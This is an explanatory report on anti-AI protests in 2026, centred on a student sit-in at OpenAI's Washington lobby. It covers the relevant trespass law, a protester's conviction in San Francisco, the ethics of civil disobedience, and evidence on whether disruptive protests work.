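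Meta replied that it had commissioned a groundwater study, which found that the data centre was unlikely to have affected the couple's water supply. Meta had an interest in that finding, but the couple's evidence is mostly about timing, and wells can fail for other reasons. Tests of the well from before construction would have helped settle the matter. If the site caused the damage, construction that disturbed the ground is a more likely cause than cooling, because the data centre gets its water from the public system.

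The county's other problem, its water supply, is easier to document. The Times reported that Meta's site used about 500,000 gallons a day, roughly a tenth of the county's total use, and that the county expected a water shortage by 2030. Companies were applying to build more data centres there.

Gupta's literal statement about water is also true, though drought, old pipes and pollution threaten far more people's drinking water than AI does. The stronger claims hold only locally. Data centres already strain water supplies in some small or dry districts, and will probably do so in more of them if companies keep building in such places with evaporative cooling. The evidence that data centres have made anyone's drinking water dirty is much weaker, and nothing in the national figures suggests that they threaten clean water for a whole generation.

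## What the law says about occupying a lobby

Sitting in the lobby of a Washington office building usually becomes a crime when people stay after someone in charge has told them to leave. If any of the 13 went to trial, the judge would need to know who told them to leave and whether they heard. Their reasons for protesting, which concerned jobs, water and super PACs, would make almost no difference to the verdict.

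### Unlawful entry

The D.C. Law Library's *§ 22–3302. Unlawful entry on property* gives the official text of the offence. A person can commit it on private property by entering without lawful authority and against the will of the occupant or "the person lawfully in charge". A person already inside without lawful authority to remain can also commit it by refusing to leave when the occupant or person in charge demands it.

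The students' conduct fits a refusal to leave better than an unlawful entry. Visitors can walk into the lobby from the street, so the students could say that they came in like anyone else. Prosecutors might still try to prove an unlawful entry. The D.C. Court of Appeals (2013) dealt with a similar argument in *Adam Jaramillo Ortberg v. United States*. Ortberg, a protester, had entered a room at the W Hotel during an invitation-only fundraiser for a member of Congress, and he argued that the room was not clearly closed to people in the hotel lobby. The court said that unlawful entry requires only general intent, which roughly means that prosecutors had to show he meant to go in, but not that he had any further purpose. The students have a better argument than Ortberg because they seem to have stayed in the lobby. But more than 30 people with a large banner are not ordinary visitors, and a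 judge might decide that they knew they were not welcome.

Lawful authority is a legal right to be on a property regardless of the owner's wishes. The D.C. Court of Appeals gives the example of emergency responders. A firefighter can enter the lobby over the owner's objections, but a visitor needs permission, which the owner can withdraw. A person who reasonably and honestly believed they had permission has a defence. The D.C. Court of Appeals (2020) noted this in the case of a man who said he was helping his aunt move into a building that had barred him. A student who had just walked in might use this defence, but it would be very hard to do so after a guard had told them to leave.

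The demand to leave has to come from someone with the authority to make it. Demonstrators who sat down in a White House corridor argued that only the president could order them out. Judge Terry recalls in a later opinion that the court called this "highly unreasonable" and accepted an order from the police commander responsible for the building's security. A guard or manager at the Gallup Building would therefore almost certainly have that authority. OpenAI's authority is less clear, because a fifth-floor tenant does not obviously control a shared lobby.

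Lawyers also argue about what the demand to leave must include. In the D.C. Court of Appeals case *Glosser & Malimon v. US* (2024), one defendant said police should have made clear she had to leave the Capitol grounds, not just the spot where she was standing. The government said a simple direction to leave was enough. This ambiguity is a problem on large open grounds, but it would rarely arise in a lobby with a street door.

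Police who expect a trial can be very careful about the demand to leave. In *Grogan v. United States*, a 1981 D.C. Court of Appeals case, a receptionist, the building manager and the police all told demonstrators at a sit-in to leave, and a few did. The police waited for the centre's acting director to arrive and repeat the order, and for a photographer to take pictures, before they arrested anyone.

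Refusal to leave is the simplest element, because staying put is enough. Anyone who walked out of the Gallup Building when told to would not have committed this form of the offence. Two hours was certainly long enough for someone to give the order, but neither news report says who gave it, when, or in what words, so outsiders can't check whether the police had a good case against each of the 13.

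The maximum penalty for unlawful entry in a private building is 180 days in jail, a fine, or both. *Unlawful entry*, a page by the Washington defence firm Scrofano Law, lists the maximum fine as $1,000. For a public building, the maximum jail term is six months, which is a few days longer. This matters because D.C. law generally guarantees a jury only when the maximum is above 180 days. The 13 would normally have faced a judge alone, while a protester who refuses to leave a government office can usually have a jury.

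In a public building, prosecutors also have to prove an "additional, specific factor" beyond the order to leave. The D.C. Court of Appeals found in *Morris v. US* (2025) that the standard jury instruction did not explain this clearly. The case concerned a man who would not leave the Supreme Court clerk's office, where he was trying to file a petition in person against the court's procedures. The extra requirement does not apply to a private lobby, so the students would have had somewhat better legal protection in a government office than in OpenAI's building.

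### Speech on private property

The First Amendment stops the government from suppressing speech, but it generally does not require private owners to allow it on their property. In *Lloyd Corp. v. Tanner* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that an Oregon shopping mall could stop people from handing out leaflets against the Vietnam War. The Court did not think that inviting the public in to shop turned the mall into a public square. An office lobby is open to the public for an even narrower purpose.

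There are exceptions. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court protected a Jehovah's Witness distributing religious literature in a company-owned town, because the company ran the streets much as a government would. States can also give speakers more protection than the federal Constitution does. California requires some large shopping centres to admit peaceful petitioners, a rule the Court upheld in *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980). These exceptions offer little protection to people occupying a shared office lobby in Washington.

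The police are part of the government, so the First Amendment applies to them, and they could not lawfully arrest people for what a banner says. But unlawful entry covers anyone who refuses to leave, whatever their reason for staying. The building's managers, unlike the police, may tell protesters to leave because they dislike the message.

The students had much stronger rights on the pavement outside. They could have held up the same banner and signs, chanted, handed out leaflets, and told OpenAI's staff and visitors what they thought of them. District law does not require a permit for a protest on the public pavement if other pedestrians can still get past, or for a group of fewer than 50 that keeps out of the road. Blocking the doors after police told them to stop would have been a separate offence.

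It is not always obvious where private property ends and the public pavement begins. Easterly (2020), writing for the D.C. Court of Appeals, describes a ticket reseller whom the Washington Nationals baseball club had barred from its "property and grounds". Police arrested him for unlawful entry when he walked onto a pavement beside the stadium. Protesters outside an office building with a forecourt could run into the same problem, and would be safer standing close to the kerb.

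### The 13 cases

The US Attorney's Office, part of the federal Justice Department, prosecutes unlawful entry in Washington, which has no elected district attorney. The decision about the 13 therefore rested with the administration that Sunrise accuses of authoritarianism. There is no evidence that this affected the cases.

Arrests at a protest can end in several ways. Prosecutors may decline to file charges, which ends the matter unless they change their minds. They may offer diversion, in which the charge is dropped after the defendant does community service or meets other conditions. For some minor offences, people can pay a small sum at the police station and forfeit it, which closes the case without a conviction. This is a common result for protesters who block a street, but it is not clear that it was available for unlawful entry. The rest plead guilty or go to trial.

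No news outlet appears to have reported which of these happened to the 13. The coverage ends with the arrests in August 2026 and does not establish whether prosecutors charged anyone. Wilkins could not identify the 13, and a criminal case is difficult to look up without a name.

Such cases can take more than a year to resolve. Police arrested 23 students and ten other people in May 2025 after a pro-Palestinian occupation of an engineering building at the University of Washington, in Seattle. Sixteen months later, they had entered a diversion agreement under which the court will dismiss the trespassing charges if they keep to its terms, according to Through the Static's *UW33 avoid trespassing charges after on-campus arrests in May 2025* (2026). That case was in a different state with different prosecutors, so it is weak evidence of what the 13 could expect.

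### Wynd Kaufmyn and the chained doors

Only one AI protester, Wynd Kaufmyn, appears to have been convicted at trial and jailed. She taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years and is a leading member of Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on AI development. On 22 February 2025, she joined a blockade of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Another member, Guido Reichstadter, locked the front door's handles together with a steel chain, according to the public broadcaster KQED, and the protesters sat down in front.

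OpenAI called the police. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) says officers told the group they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The group refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain.

Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. Although the last charge refers to a riot, prosecutors mentioned no violence in their own account.

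Kaufmyn and her co-defendants did not deny blocking the doors. They told KQED they were going to court to draw attention to their cause, and Stop AI called it the first trial in which ordinary jurors would consider whether AI might cause human extinction. Their lawyers wanted Sam Altman to testify, and in November 2025 a member of the defence team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The court quashed it in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, but Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it.

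### The necessity defence

Altman's testimony was supposed to support a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a worse harm. Stop AI had planned to use the same defence in an earlier case over blockades in 2024, on the ground that OpenAI was "building something that could kill everyone".

The usual example of the necessity defense is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin during a blizzard. In California, the defendant must show that there was an emergency, that no adequate legal alternative existed, and that the crime did not create a greater danger than the one it was meant to avoid. She must also have believed that the act was necessary, and a reasonable person in her position would have believed it too.

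Kaufmyn's sincerity was probably the easiest part of her defense. She told KQED that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. Some eminent researchers, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who testified for her, also take the risk very seriously. But a juror who agreed with Russell about the danger could still doubt that chaining a door would reduce it. KQED reports that the protest took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, so the blockade can't have delayed much research. Kaufmyn could also have lobbied for a ban, and she turned to San Francisco's legislators after her conviction.

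In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected this defence for protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Arizona over American involvement in El Salvador. The court ruled that necessity could never excuse "indirect" civil disobedience, which means breaking a law that one does not object to in order to protest against something else. The ruling does not bind state courts in California or the local courts in Washington, but its reasoning is still a serious obstacle, because protesters who hope to change government policy can nearly always try to persuade the government lawfully.

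The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts, the San Francisco District Attorney announced on 9 June 2026. The jurors were not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law, according to the Israeli news report *הראשונה בעולם* (ynet, 2026). It is unclear whether the judge formally allowed them to acquit her on grounds of necessity.

The students in Washington would have found it harder to use the same defence. They were worried about graduate jobs, water and elections, which are serious matters but not emergencies that a two-hour occupation could prevent. They had also come during an election campaign, when there was an obvious lawful alternative.

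### A week in jail

The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days, and she expected to serve seven with credit for good conduct. Her term began on Friday 14 August, four days after the sit-in at the Gallup Building. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. In Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said the judge had thrown out the business interference conviction "because of first amendment issues". That would explain why Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) lists only three convictions.

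Kaufmyn seems to be the first person to serve a sentence after a conviction over an anti-AI protest. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that she is believed to be the first person jailed over one, but Reichstadter was already in San Francisco's county jail in December 2025 for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". The chain partly supports her claim, because people may need to leave a building quickly, even on a Saturday. Her stronger point is that the police offered the protesters a place to continue a few feet away, which makes it hard to argue that the city punished Kaufmyn for her opinions.

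Kaufmyn said that she was "not the one that should be in jail". *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI* (Khan, 2026) condemns the sentence on behalf of a human rights group and reports that supporters call her the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk". But Parks was protesting the segregation rule she broke, while Kaufmyn does not object to trespass law. The complaint about the sentence is more persuasive. A week in jail is a lot for a 69-year-old who hurt nobody, though it is far below the year she could have faced.

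Some defence lawyers think San Francisco has become unusually harsh. Jac Lyons, who worked on the case of pro-Palestinian protesters jailed for a 2024 demonstration on the Golden Gate Bridge, said the city now punishes "any form of dissent", according to KALW's *Pro-Palestine protestors get jail time for 2024 Golden Gate Bridge demonstration* (2026). Jenkins replied that she encourages people to exercise their First Amendment rights. Two jail terms in one summer suggest she is firm with protesters who block things, but they don't show that she treats quieter dissent the same way.

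Kaufmyn's sentence is a poor guide to what might happen to the 13. A chain is meant to keep everybody else out, and does so until someone cuts it. People sitting in a lobby may be noisy and in the way, but others can usually walk round them, and neither news report says that the students blocked the doors or the lifts. Two of the charges against Kaufmyn concerned interference with a business, which is not an element of unlawful entry in Washington. Both groups did, however, stay on private property after they could have moved outside.

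### Whether it was right to break the law

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls gives the classic account of civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually intended to change laws or government policies. By accepting the legal consequences, the protester shows that she respects the legal system as a whole and is not just exempting herself from a rule she finds inconvenient. Martin Luther King similarly wrote in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963) that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do it openly and be willing to accept the penalty.

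The sit-in fits this description well. The students acted in daylight behind a large banner, nobody has reported any violence, and Gupta said her friends had chosen to risk arrest. It is less clear whether they accepted punishment, because their pleas are unknown. That may not matter much, since some later philosophers, including Kimberley Brownlee and Candice Delmas, doubt that a protester with a just cause has any duty to welcome a penalty.

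But fitting the description does not justify the sit-in. Rawls thought that protesters should normally have tried lawful means first, in good faith and without success. The students could lawfully vote in twelve weeks, campaign for candidates who refused the industry's money, or demonstrate on the pavement. Local victories over data centres had shown that lawful opposition to the industry could succeed.

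The organisers could reply that political channels can be open but ineffective, and that an election every two years is a weak remedy if donors have more access to Congress than other citizens do. Rawls would have taken this seriously, because he thought that wealth should not buy political influence. He also thought that civil disobedience was best suited to clear violations of equal basic rights, so the complaint about elections is a better justification than the complaints about jobs and water. However, the students overstated the complaint about elections on their signs.

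Fairness is a further difficulty, because a principle that lets anyone occupy a building when they believe politics has failed would also let equally sincere people occupy abortion clinics, newspaper offices and the headquarters of climate groups. Sunrise would presumably object if its own offices were occupied. The students need a reason that depends on the strength of their evidence, and not only on how strongly they feel.

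The more harm a protest does, the stronger its evidence has to be. The two-hour sit-in caused the building's tenants some inconvenience and took up some police time, which is little harm for drawing attention to a real problem with money in politics. The sit-in therefore seems defensible, though the case is fairly close because the students had lawful alternatives. A longer occupation, or one that trapped people inside, would need a much better argument than the students gave. Even so, the police were not wrong to arrest them. The building's owner was entitled to have its lobby back, and protesters who deliberately risk arrest to make a point have little reason to complain about being arrested.

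## Do such protests work?

The sit-in got a little press attention, and no politician or company seems to have changed course because of it. That is a poor result for a campaign that wanted senators to give up the industry's money. But protesters may also hope to win over the public or bring in recruits, and these aims can conflict. A widely publicized blockade may make most people who hear about it dislike the protesters.

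### Who reported it

Few outlets other than Futurism and Common Dreams seem to have covered the sit-in, and apparently no large American newspaper or broadcaster did. Wilkins treated it as a sign that AI had become an "omni-cause" for Americans across the political spectrum, and noted that arrests at AI protests were increasing. *AI Protest in US* (2026), a Marathi-language report from Pudhari News in India, similarly used the 13 arrests to introduce the reasons people in America and Europe oppose AI.

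The conservative site Legal Insurrection covered the arrests three days later in *Student Activists Arrested After 'Occupying' Entrance to DC Office for AI Lobbyists* (LaChance, 2026). The headline put "occupying" in quotation marks, and the site filed the article under "college insurrection", its general tag for college news. The headline was more accurate than Futurism's summary about where the students were, and the line beneath it quoted Gupta's warning about "the people and the billionaires", so readers who disagreed with her still saw her argument in her own words.

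The protest in Bellevue four days later seems to have reached more people, although there is no sign that police arrested anyone. Bishop reports that it drew national attention, including from the New York Post, which called it "cringeworthy". Hot pink vests and a song are more eye-catching than students sitting on a floor, but they are also easier to mock. HotAir, another conservative site, made a similar complaint about a small protest in September. Its headline, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Welborn, 2026), treats the props as a reason to doubt that the alarm was genuine.

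### What the public already thought

Many Americans were worried about AI well before students occupied the Gallup Building. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50 per cent of adults said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. By May 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll had found that 80 per cent were concerned, according to an automated summary of the article *AI's Bad Reputation Gives Democrats a Golden Opportunity*. Pew and Quinnipiac asked different questions, so their results don't show that concern rose between the two polls. Gallup had also found before the sit-in that most Democrats and most Republicans oppose data centres near their homes.

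The students therefore can't take credit for turning the public against AI. They had more room to change how much people care about it, because AI still ranked low among the public's priorities in June. A protest that raised its ranking would matter even if it changed nobody's opinion of AI. No pollster seems to have asked about the sit-in, so its effect on the public's opinions and priorities is unknown.

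Legislators were already responding to public anger too. Fortune (2026) reported in April that this anger had grown strong enough to shift legislative agendas, citing New York State's proposed three-year moratorium on data centre permits. On the day of the sit-in, Representative Greg Casar led 18 members of Congress in asking the Speaker to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They warned that AI could displace millions of workers, which was close to one of Gupta's complaints. Their letter was probably in preparation before the sit-in, since members of Congress rarely draft and co-sign one in an afternoon.

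Casar later joined Bernie Sanders in introducing a bill to halt the development of AI that surpasses human abilities. Common Dreams reported the bill alongside news of OpenAI's security failures. Those failures are a much more likely reason for the bill than the sit-in, which was about jobs, water and elections.

### Experiments on disruptive protest

*The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which people learned about a protest and then rated their support for the movement behind it. Some protests were moderate, while others used extreme tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. People supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics, whether the protesters were animal rights, anti-Trump or anti-abortion activists. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the cause itself.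 They tended to see the extreme tactics as immoral, and so identified less with the people using them.

A movement's more disruptive groups can raise or lower support for its moderate ones, though, which researchers call the radical flank effect. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, always described the same way, and a second group whose tactics and demands varied. When the second group used radical tactics such as property destruction, the moderates seemed less radical by comparison and gained support. Radical demands alone did not produce this effect.

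The best field evidence comes from Britain. In November 2022, supporters of the climate group Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic on several days. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), by Markus Ostarek and colleagues, used surveys of about 1,400 adults before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But the study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, and a UN climate summit opened that week, which may explain part of the rise.

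These findings are compatible because disruption benefits a different group from the one that carries it out. If they apply to AI protests, Sunrise and QuitGPT might lose some support by occupying lobbies, while more moderate critics of the industry gain some.

These findings probably apply only weakly to a two-hour sit-in. Feinberg and colleagues define extreme protest as highly disruptive, harmful to others, or both, and sitting in a lobby barely qualifies. A mild protest should do less damage to its own group, but also less to make other groups look moderate. Most Americans also could not name a moderate AI group that might benefit, whereas Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for about fifty years.

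The sit-in also had a very small audience. In the experiments, the researchers told every participant about the protest, and the M25 protests were national news. Suppose, generously, that 1 per cent of American adults heard about the sit-in and that their support for some moderate group rose by 2.6 percentage points, as in Britain. National support would then rise by 0.026 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

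### Recruits

Common Dreams reported that the organisers held a training on campus organising before the protest, so they clearly wanted recruits. Neither Sunrise nor QuitGPT appears to have published how many people joined afterwards.

The sit-in may have had its largest effect on the people who took part. In *Freedom Summer* (1988), the sociologist Doug McAdam compared students who went to Mississippi in 1964 to register Black voters with students who were accepted to the project but stayed home. About twenty years later, those who went were still more politically active. The comparison is a good one because both groups had applied. But the Mississippi volunteers spent weeks in serious danger, and a sit-in that lasted one Monday afternoon is unlikely to change many participants' lives as much.

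Large protests can recruit people who were not there. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam and colleagues, studied the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain reduced attendance in some places and had nothing to do with local politics, so comparing rainy and dry places was almost like running an experiment. Places with good weather had bigger rallies, a stronger local movement afterwards, and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterms. These results are encouraging for a campaign of many local actions like Dump Big Tech, but the Tea Party's advantage came from the size of its crowds.

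Crowds in San Francisco do not suggest that the movement against AI grew much after August. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) describes a march between the three companies' offices on Saturday 11 July, a month before the sit-in. About two dozen people joined a rally outside Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, on Thursday 17 September, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). About two dozen also protested outside OpenAI on Tuesday 20 October. Weekday protests usually attract fewer people than a Saturday march, so these smaller crowds don't prove that the movement shrank.

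### The protests that followed

Activists held several more protests against AI companies that autumn, including one at OpenAI's developer day in September. The table compares the sit-in with the better-documented ones.

| Date (2026) | Place | Organisers and demand | Numbers | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Lobby of OpenAI's building, Washington | Sunrise and QuitGPT; politicians to refuse technology companies' money | More than 30 | 13 |
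| 14 August | Lobby of OpenAI's office, Bellevue | Part of a national campaign against AI expansion | Unknown | None known |
| 17 September | Outside Dreamforce, San Francisco | "Stop the AI Race" | About two dozen | None known |
| 20 October | Outside OpenAI, San Francisco, and elsewhere | Irreplaceable; a freeze on AI development and federal rules | About two dozen in San Francisco | None known |
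| 26 October | Seattle AI Week | Troublemakers; opposition to more data centres | Unknown | None known |
| 9 November | Anthropic's lobby, New York | Three activist groups; no public sale of Anthropic's shares | About a dozen inside, and one or two dozen outside | 5 |

The October protest was the most ambitious. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that activists rallied across 50 cities and college campuses. The organiser, Irreplaceable, had launched only in August. Its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, so it can reach far more people than a student group can. Protesters in San Francisco carried signs about water and about Big Tech being unelected, so the complaints had changed less since earlier protests than the demand had.

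Six days later, climate activists repeatedly interrupted a panel of business and political figures who wanted Washington State to compete harder in AI (Bishop, 2026, *AI optimism meets data center backlash as protesters disrupt Seattle AI Week*). The protest was disruptive, but the people the activists wanted to influence were in the room.

The New York protest was the most like the August sit-in. Pak (2026), a photographer, reports in *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC* that police arrived after about fifteen minutes and told people to leave or face arrest. Five of about a dozen protesters stayed, knowing they would be arrested, and sat down once the police had ushered the others out. The proportion was similar in Washington, where police arrested 13 of more than 30. Perhaps that group also divided between people who accepted arrest and people who left when told to.

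Climate Defenders, New York Communities for Change and Planet Over Profit organised the New York protest. The last two had helped to organise blockades of Citigroup's headquarters over fossil fuels in 2024, so the groups did not need to get the idea from the students in Washington. Their choice of Anthropic as a target suggests that critics were beginning to look at companies other than OpenAI, which Fortune had described in April as almost the only AI company that most people could name.

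### Whether politicians gave up the money

No politician appears to have refused or returned AI money because of the sit-in. Campaigners had already been asking politicians to do so for months. KEYT reported earlier in 2026 that several Democrats were under pressure to return contributions linked to Palantir. In April, the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and 13 other organisations wrote to House Democrats whom the super PAC Leading the Future had endorsed. The project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026) names five of these Democrats and asks them to disavow the super PAC's support.

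Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026) reports that Casar said on 1 October that progressives' effort to make the super PAC toxic was having an impact. He may be right that some candidates had become warier, but he was promoting his own campaign, and other evidence from the autumn suggests otherwise. *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that members of the party's AI commission had received outsized support from the industry. A critic in Common Dreams' *'F*ck the Consultants'* (2026) complained that candidates were avoiding the whole subject because they feared attack advertisements.

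Some Democrats also heard good electoral arguments for leaving the companies alone. *Can Democrats afford to take on Big Tech?* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website that came out a week after the sit-in, describes how Juleanna Glover, a longtime adviser to chief executives, watched Elon Musk turn against the Democrats after Joe Biden's team ignored him in 2020. She was now advising Democrats not to make enemies of the other technology giants. A candidate who took her advice seriously would worry about provoking large donors, and a sit-in by 30 students in a lobby would do little to ease that worry.

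### How Tom Kean lost

Representative Tom Kean Jr., the target of the Dump Big Tech march in Summit, New Jersey, lost his seat on 3 November to Rebecca Bennett, a Democrat. He does not appear to have returned Peter Thiel's $7,000. The organisers had planned to tell voters about his record and could understandably claim some credit for his defeat.

Hayes and Yi (2026), in *Rebecca Bennett flips NJ Republican House seat for Democrats*, suggest a more obvious explanation for Kean's defeat. He had been absent from Congress for 116 days, missing more than 100 votes, and said little about why until he returned and said he had been in hospital for depression. CBS News' *GOP Rep. Tom Kean Jr. ousted in New Jersey reelection bid* also mentions the absence in its headline. Trump was unpopular in New Jersey, and Kean had always voted with him. National Democrats had made the district one of their top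 ten targets early in 2026, months before the march.

The marchers' complaints featured in the campaign. Bennett attacked Kean over his stock trading and corporate donations, and called for the reversal of *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that lets companies and other outside groups spend without limit on elections. But these are common Democratic positions, and she had entered the race in February 2025. Even if the organisers reached all 100,000 voters they hoped to reach, the experiments by Kalla and Broockman suggest that such contact changes few votes in a general election. The organisers' work may have raised turnout a little, but it probably did not decide the race.

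Kean's defeat is better evidence about the effect of campaign spending than about the effect of protest, because his side lost despite outspending the Democrats by roughly three to one on broadcast and digital advertising in the closing weeks.

### Whether OpenAI changed anything

OpenAI made no visible concession after the sit-in. Before the students arrived, Greg Brockman had already decided to stop funding Leading the Future, and the company had switched to the stricter Illinois bill. By the time Sam Altman conceded in October that AI money in politics wasn't working, he had months of bad publicity and employee complaints to consider.

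Employees seem to have influenced Brockman more than outsiders did. A company can ignore people in its lobby more easily than engineers it would struggle to replace. Protesters might still influence a company through its staff, by embarrassing them or by encouraging those who already have doubts. Pak saw a few people, probably Anthropic employees, push angrily past the protesters in New York, while others by the lifts smiled and took pictures. One photographer's impression is very weak evidence, but it suggests that a sit-in can annoy some of the people it needs to persuade.

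Student sit-ins have sometimes won what they asked for. *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (2015), by Michael Biggs and Kenneth Andrews, examined 334 cities in the American South after Black college students began sit-ins at segregated lunch counters in 1960. After accounting for local conditions that made both protest and change more likely, the study found that sit-ins greatly increased the chance that a city's lunch counters would desegregate. Protests in nearby cities also helped. Desegregation was more likely where opposition was weak and the movement had economic leverage.

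The students in Washington had almost no such leverage. A shop lost customers for as long as protesters sat at its lunch counter, and the owner could end the protest by serving them. OpenAI lost no sales on 10 August. It also couldn't grant the campaign's main demand, because only politicians can refuse donations or disavow a super PAC. The 2018 sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's office had a better target, since she would soon have real power over the climate legislation that Sunrise wanted.

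### How AI's critics disagree

AI's critics disagree about methods partly because they disagree about whether the public still needs persuading. Those who think it does have good reason to avoid annoying people, while those who think legislators are ignoring an already persuaded public have more reason to try pressure. The polls support the second view, but a blockade doesn't necessarily put pressure on legislators.

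PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most dangerous AI systems, keeps to lawful protest. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. According to Fortune (2026), it held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. That was more than three years before the students took their own complaints about AI to a company's lobbyists. A large "Pause AI" banner also hung outside OpenAI's headquarters during the San Francisco march in July 2026. The march drew hundreds of people, many more than any protest in the table is known to have attracted. People who can't risk a criminal record can join lawful protests, which is a considerable advantage for a movement that needs more people.

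Stop AI uses blockades to demand a permanent ban. Before one Saturday protest at OpenAI, it announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors. Police arrested three, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. If AI might kill everyone within a few years, even a slight chance of preventing that is worth a week in jail, which Wynd Kaufmyn received. But this assumes that a blockade improves the chances, and the experiments suggest it could make them worse by putting people off the cause.

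QuitGPT's boycott gives people a lawful way to protest that costs OpenAI money. The organisers have also tried being fun. *Closed AI* (2026), by QuitGPT, Luddites of NYC and SunriseNYC, invited people to a block party in a Manhattan park on 15 May, with music, food and art. Three months later QuitGPT helped organise the sit-in, so it evidently sees boycotts and disruption as complementary.

Other critics spend money to support candidates. Chris Larsen, a billionaire crypto investor, launched a super PAC that spent nearly $2 million supporting Alex Bores, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Bores lost, but this is probably a more direct way to influence Congress than occupying a lobby. Welcoming such help would be awkward for the students, because they object to billionaires' power over elections. Axios noted in June that the industry's spending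 had made AI a more visible issue for voters, so Leading the Future may have helped the students' cause more than some of its opponents did.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, people who had nothing to do with it had to answer for it, and Stop AI's blockades came under new scrutiny. The suspect also went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he tried to shatter the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down, according to Fortune. He had been active on PauseAI's server on Discord, an online chat service. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the violence and said he had never been a member of either group.

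OpenAI had an earlier scare in November 2025, when it locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by a man who had said hours before that he was no longer part of Stop AI. The two incidents make it easier for a company to treat the next protesters in its lobby as a danger, though neither shows that peaceful blockades lead to violence. Staff may also be frightened even when the protesters are harmless.

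Critics of AI have good reason to worry that violence will discredit them. *Agenda Seeding* (2020), by the political scientist Omar Wasow, studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Violent protests seem to have shifted white voters towards the Republicans, by an estimated 1.5 to 7.9 per cent in 1968. Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of violence from other local differences. Newspapers covered non-violent protests largely as a civil rights issue, especially when the authorities met them with force, but covered violent ones as crime and disorder.

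One man's alleged attack on a house is very different from the riots of 1968, and it would probably take many more such attacks to sway an election. The effect on news coverage is a more immediate concern, because journalists who ask PauseAI about a suspect's chat messages have less time to ask about its proposals. Groups that plan to enter buildings also have an extra reason to announce that they are peaceful and keep the exits clear, since the people inside may remember what happened in April.
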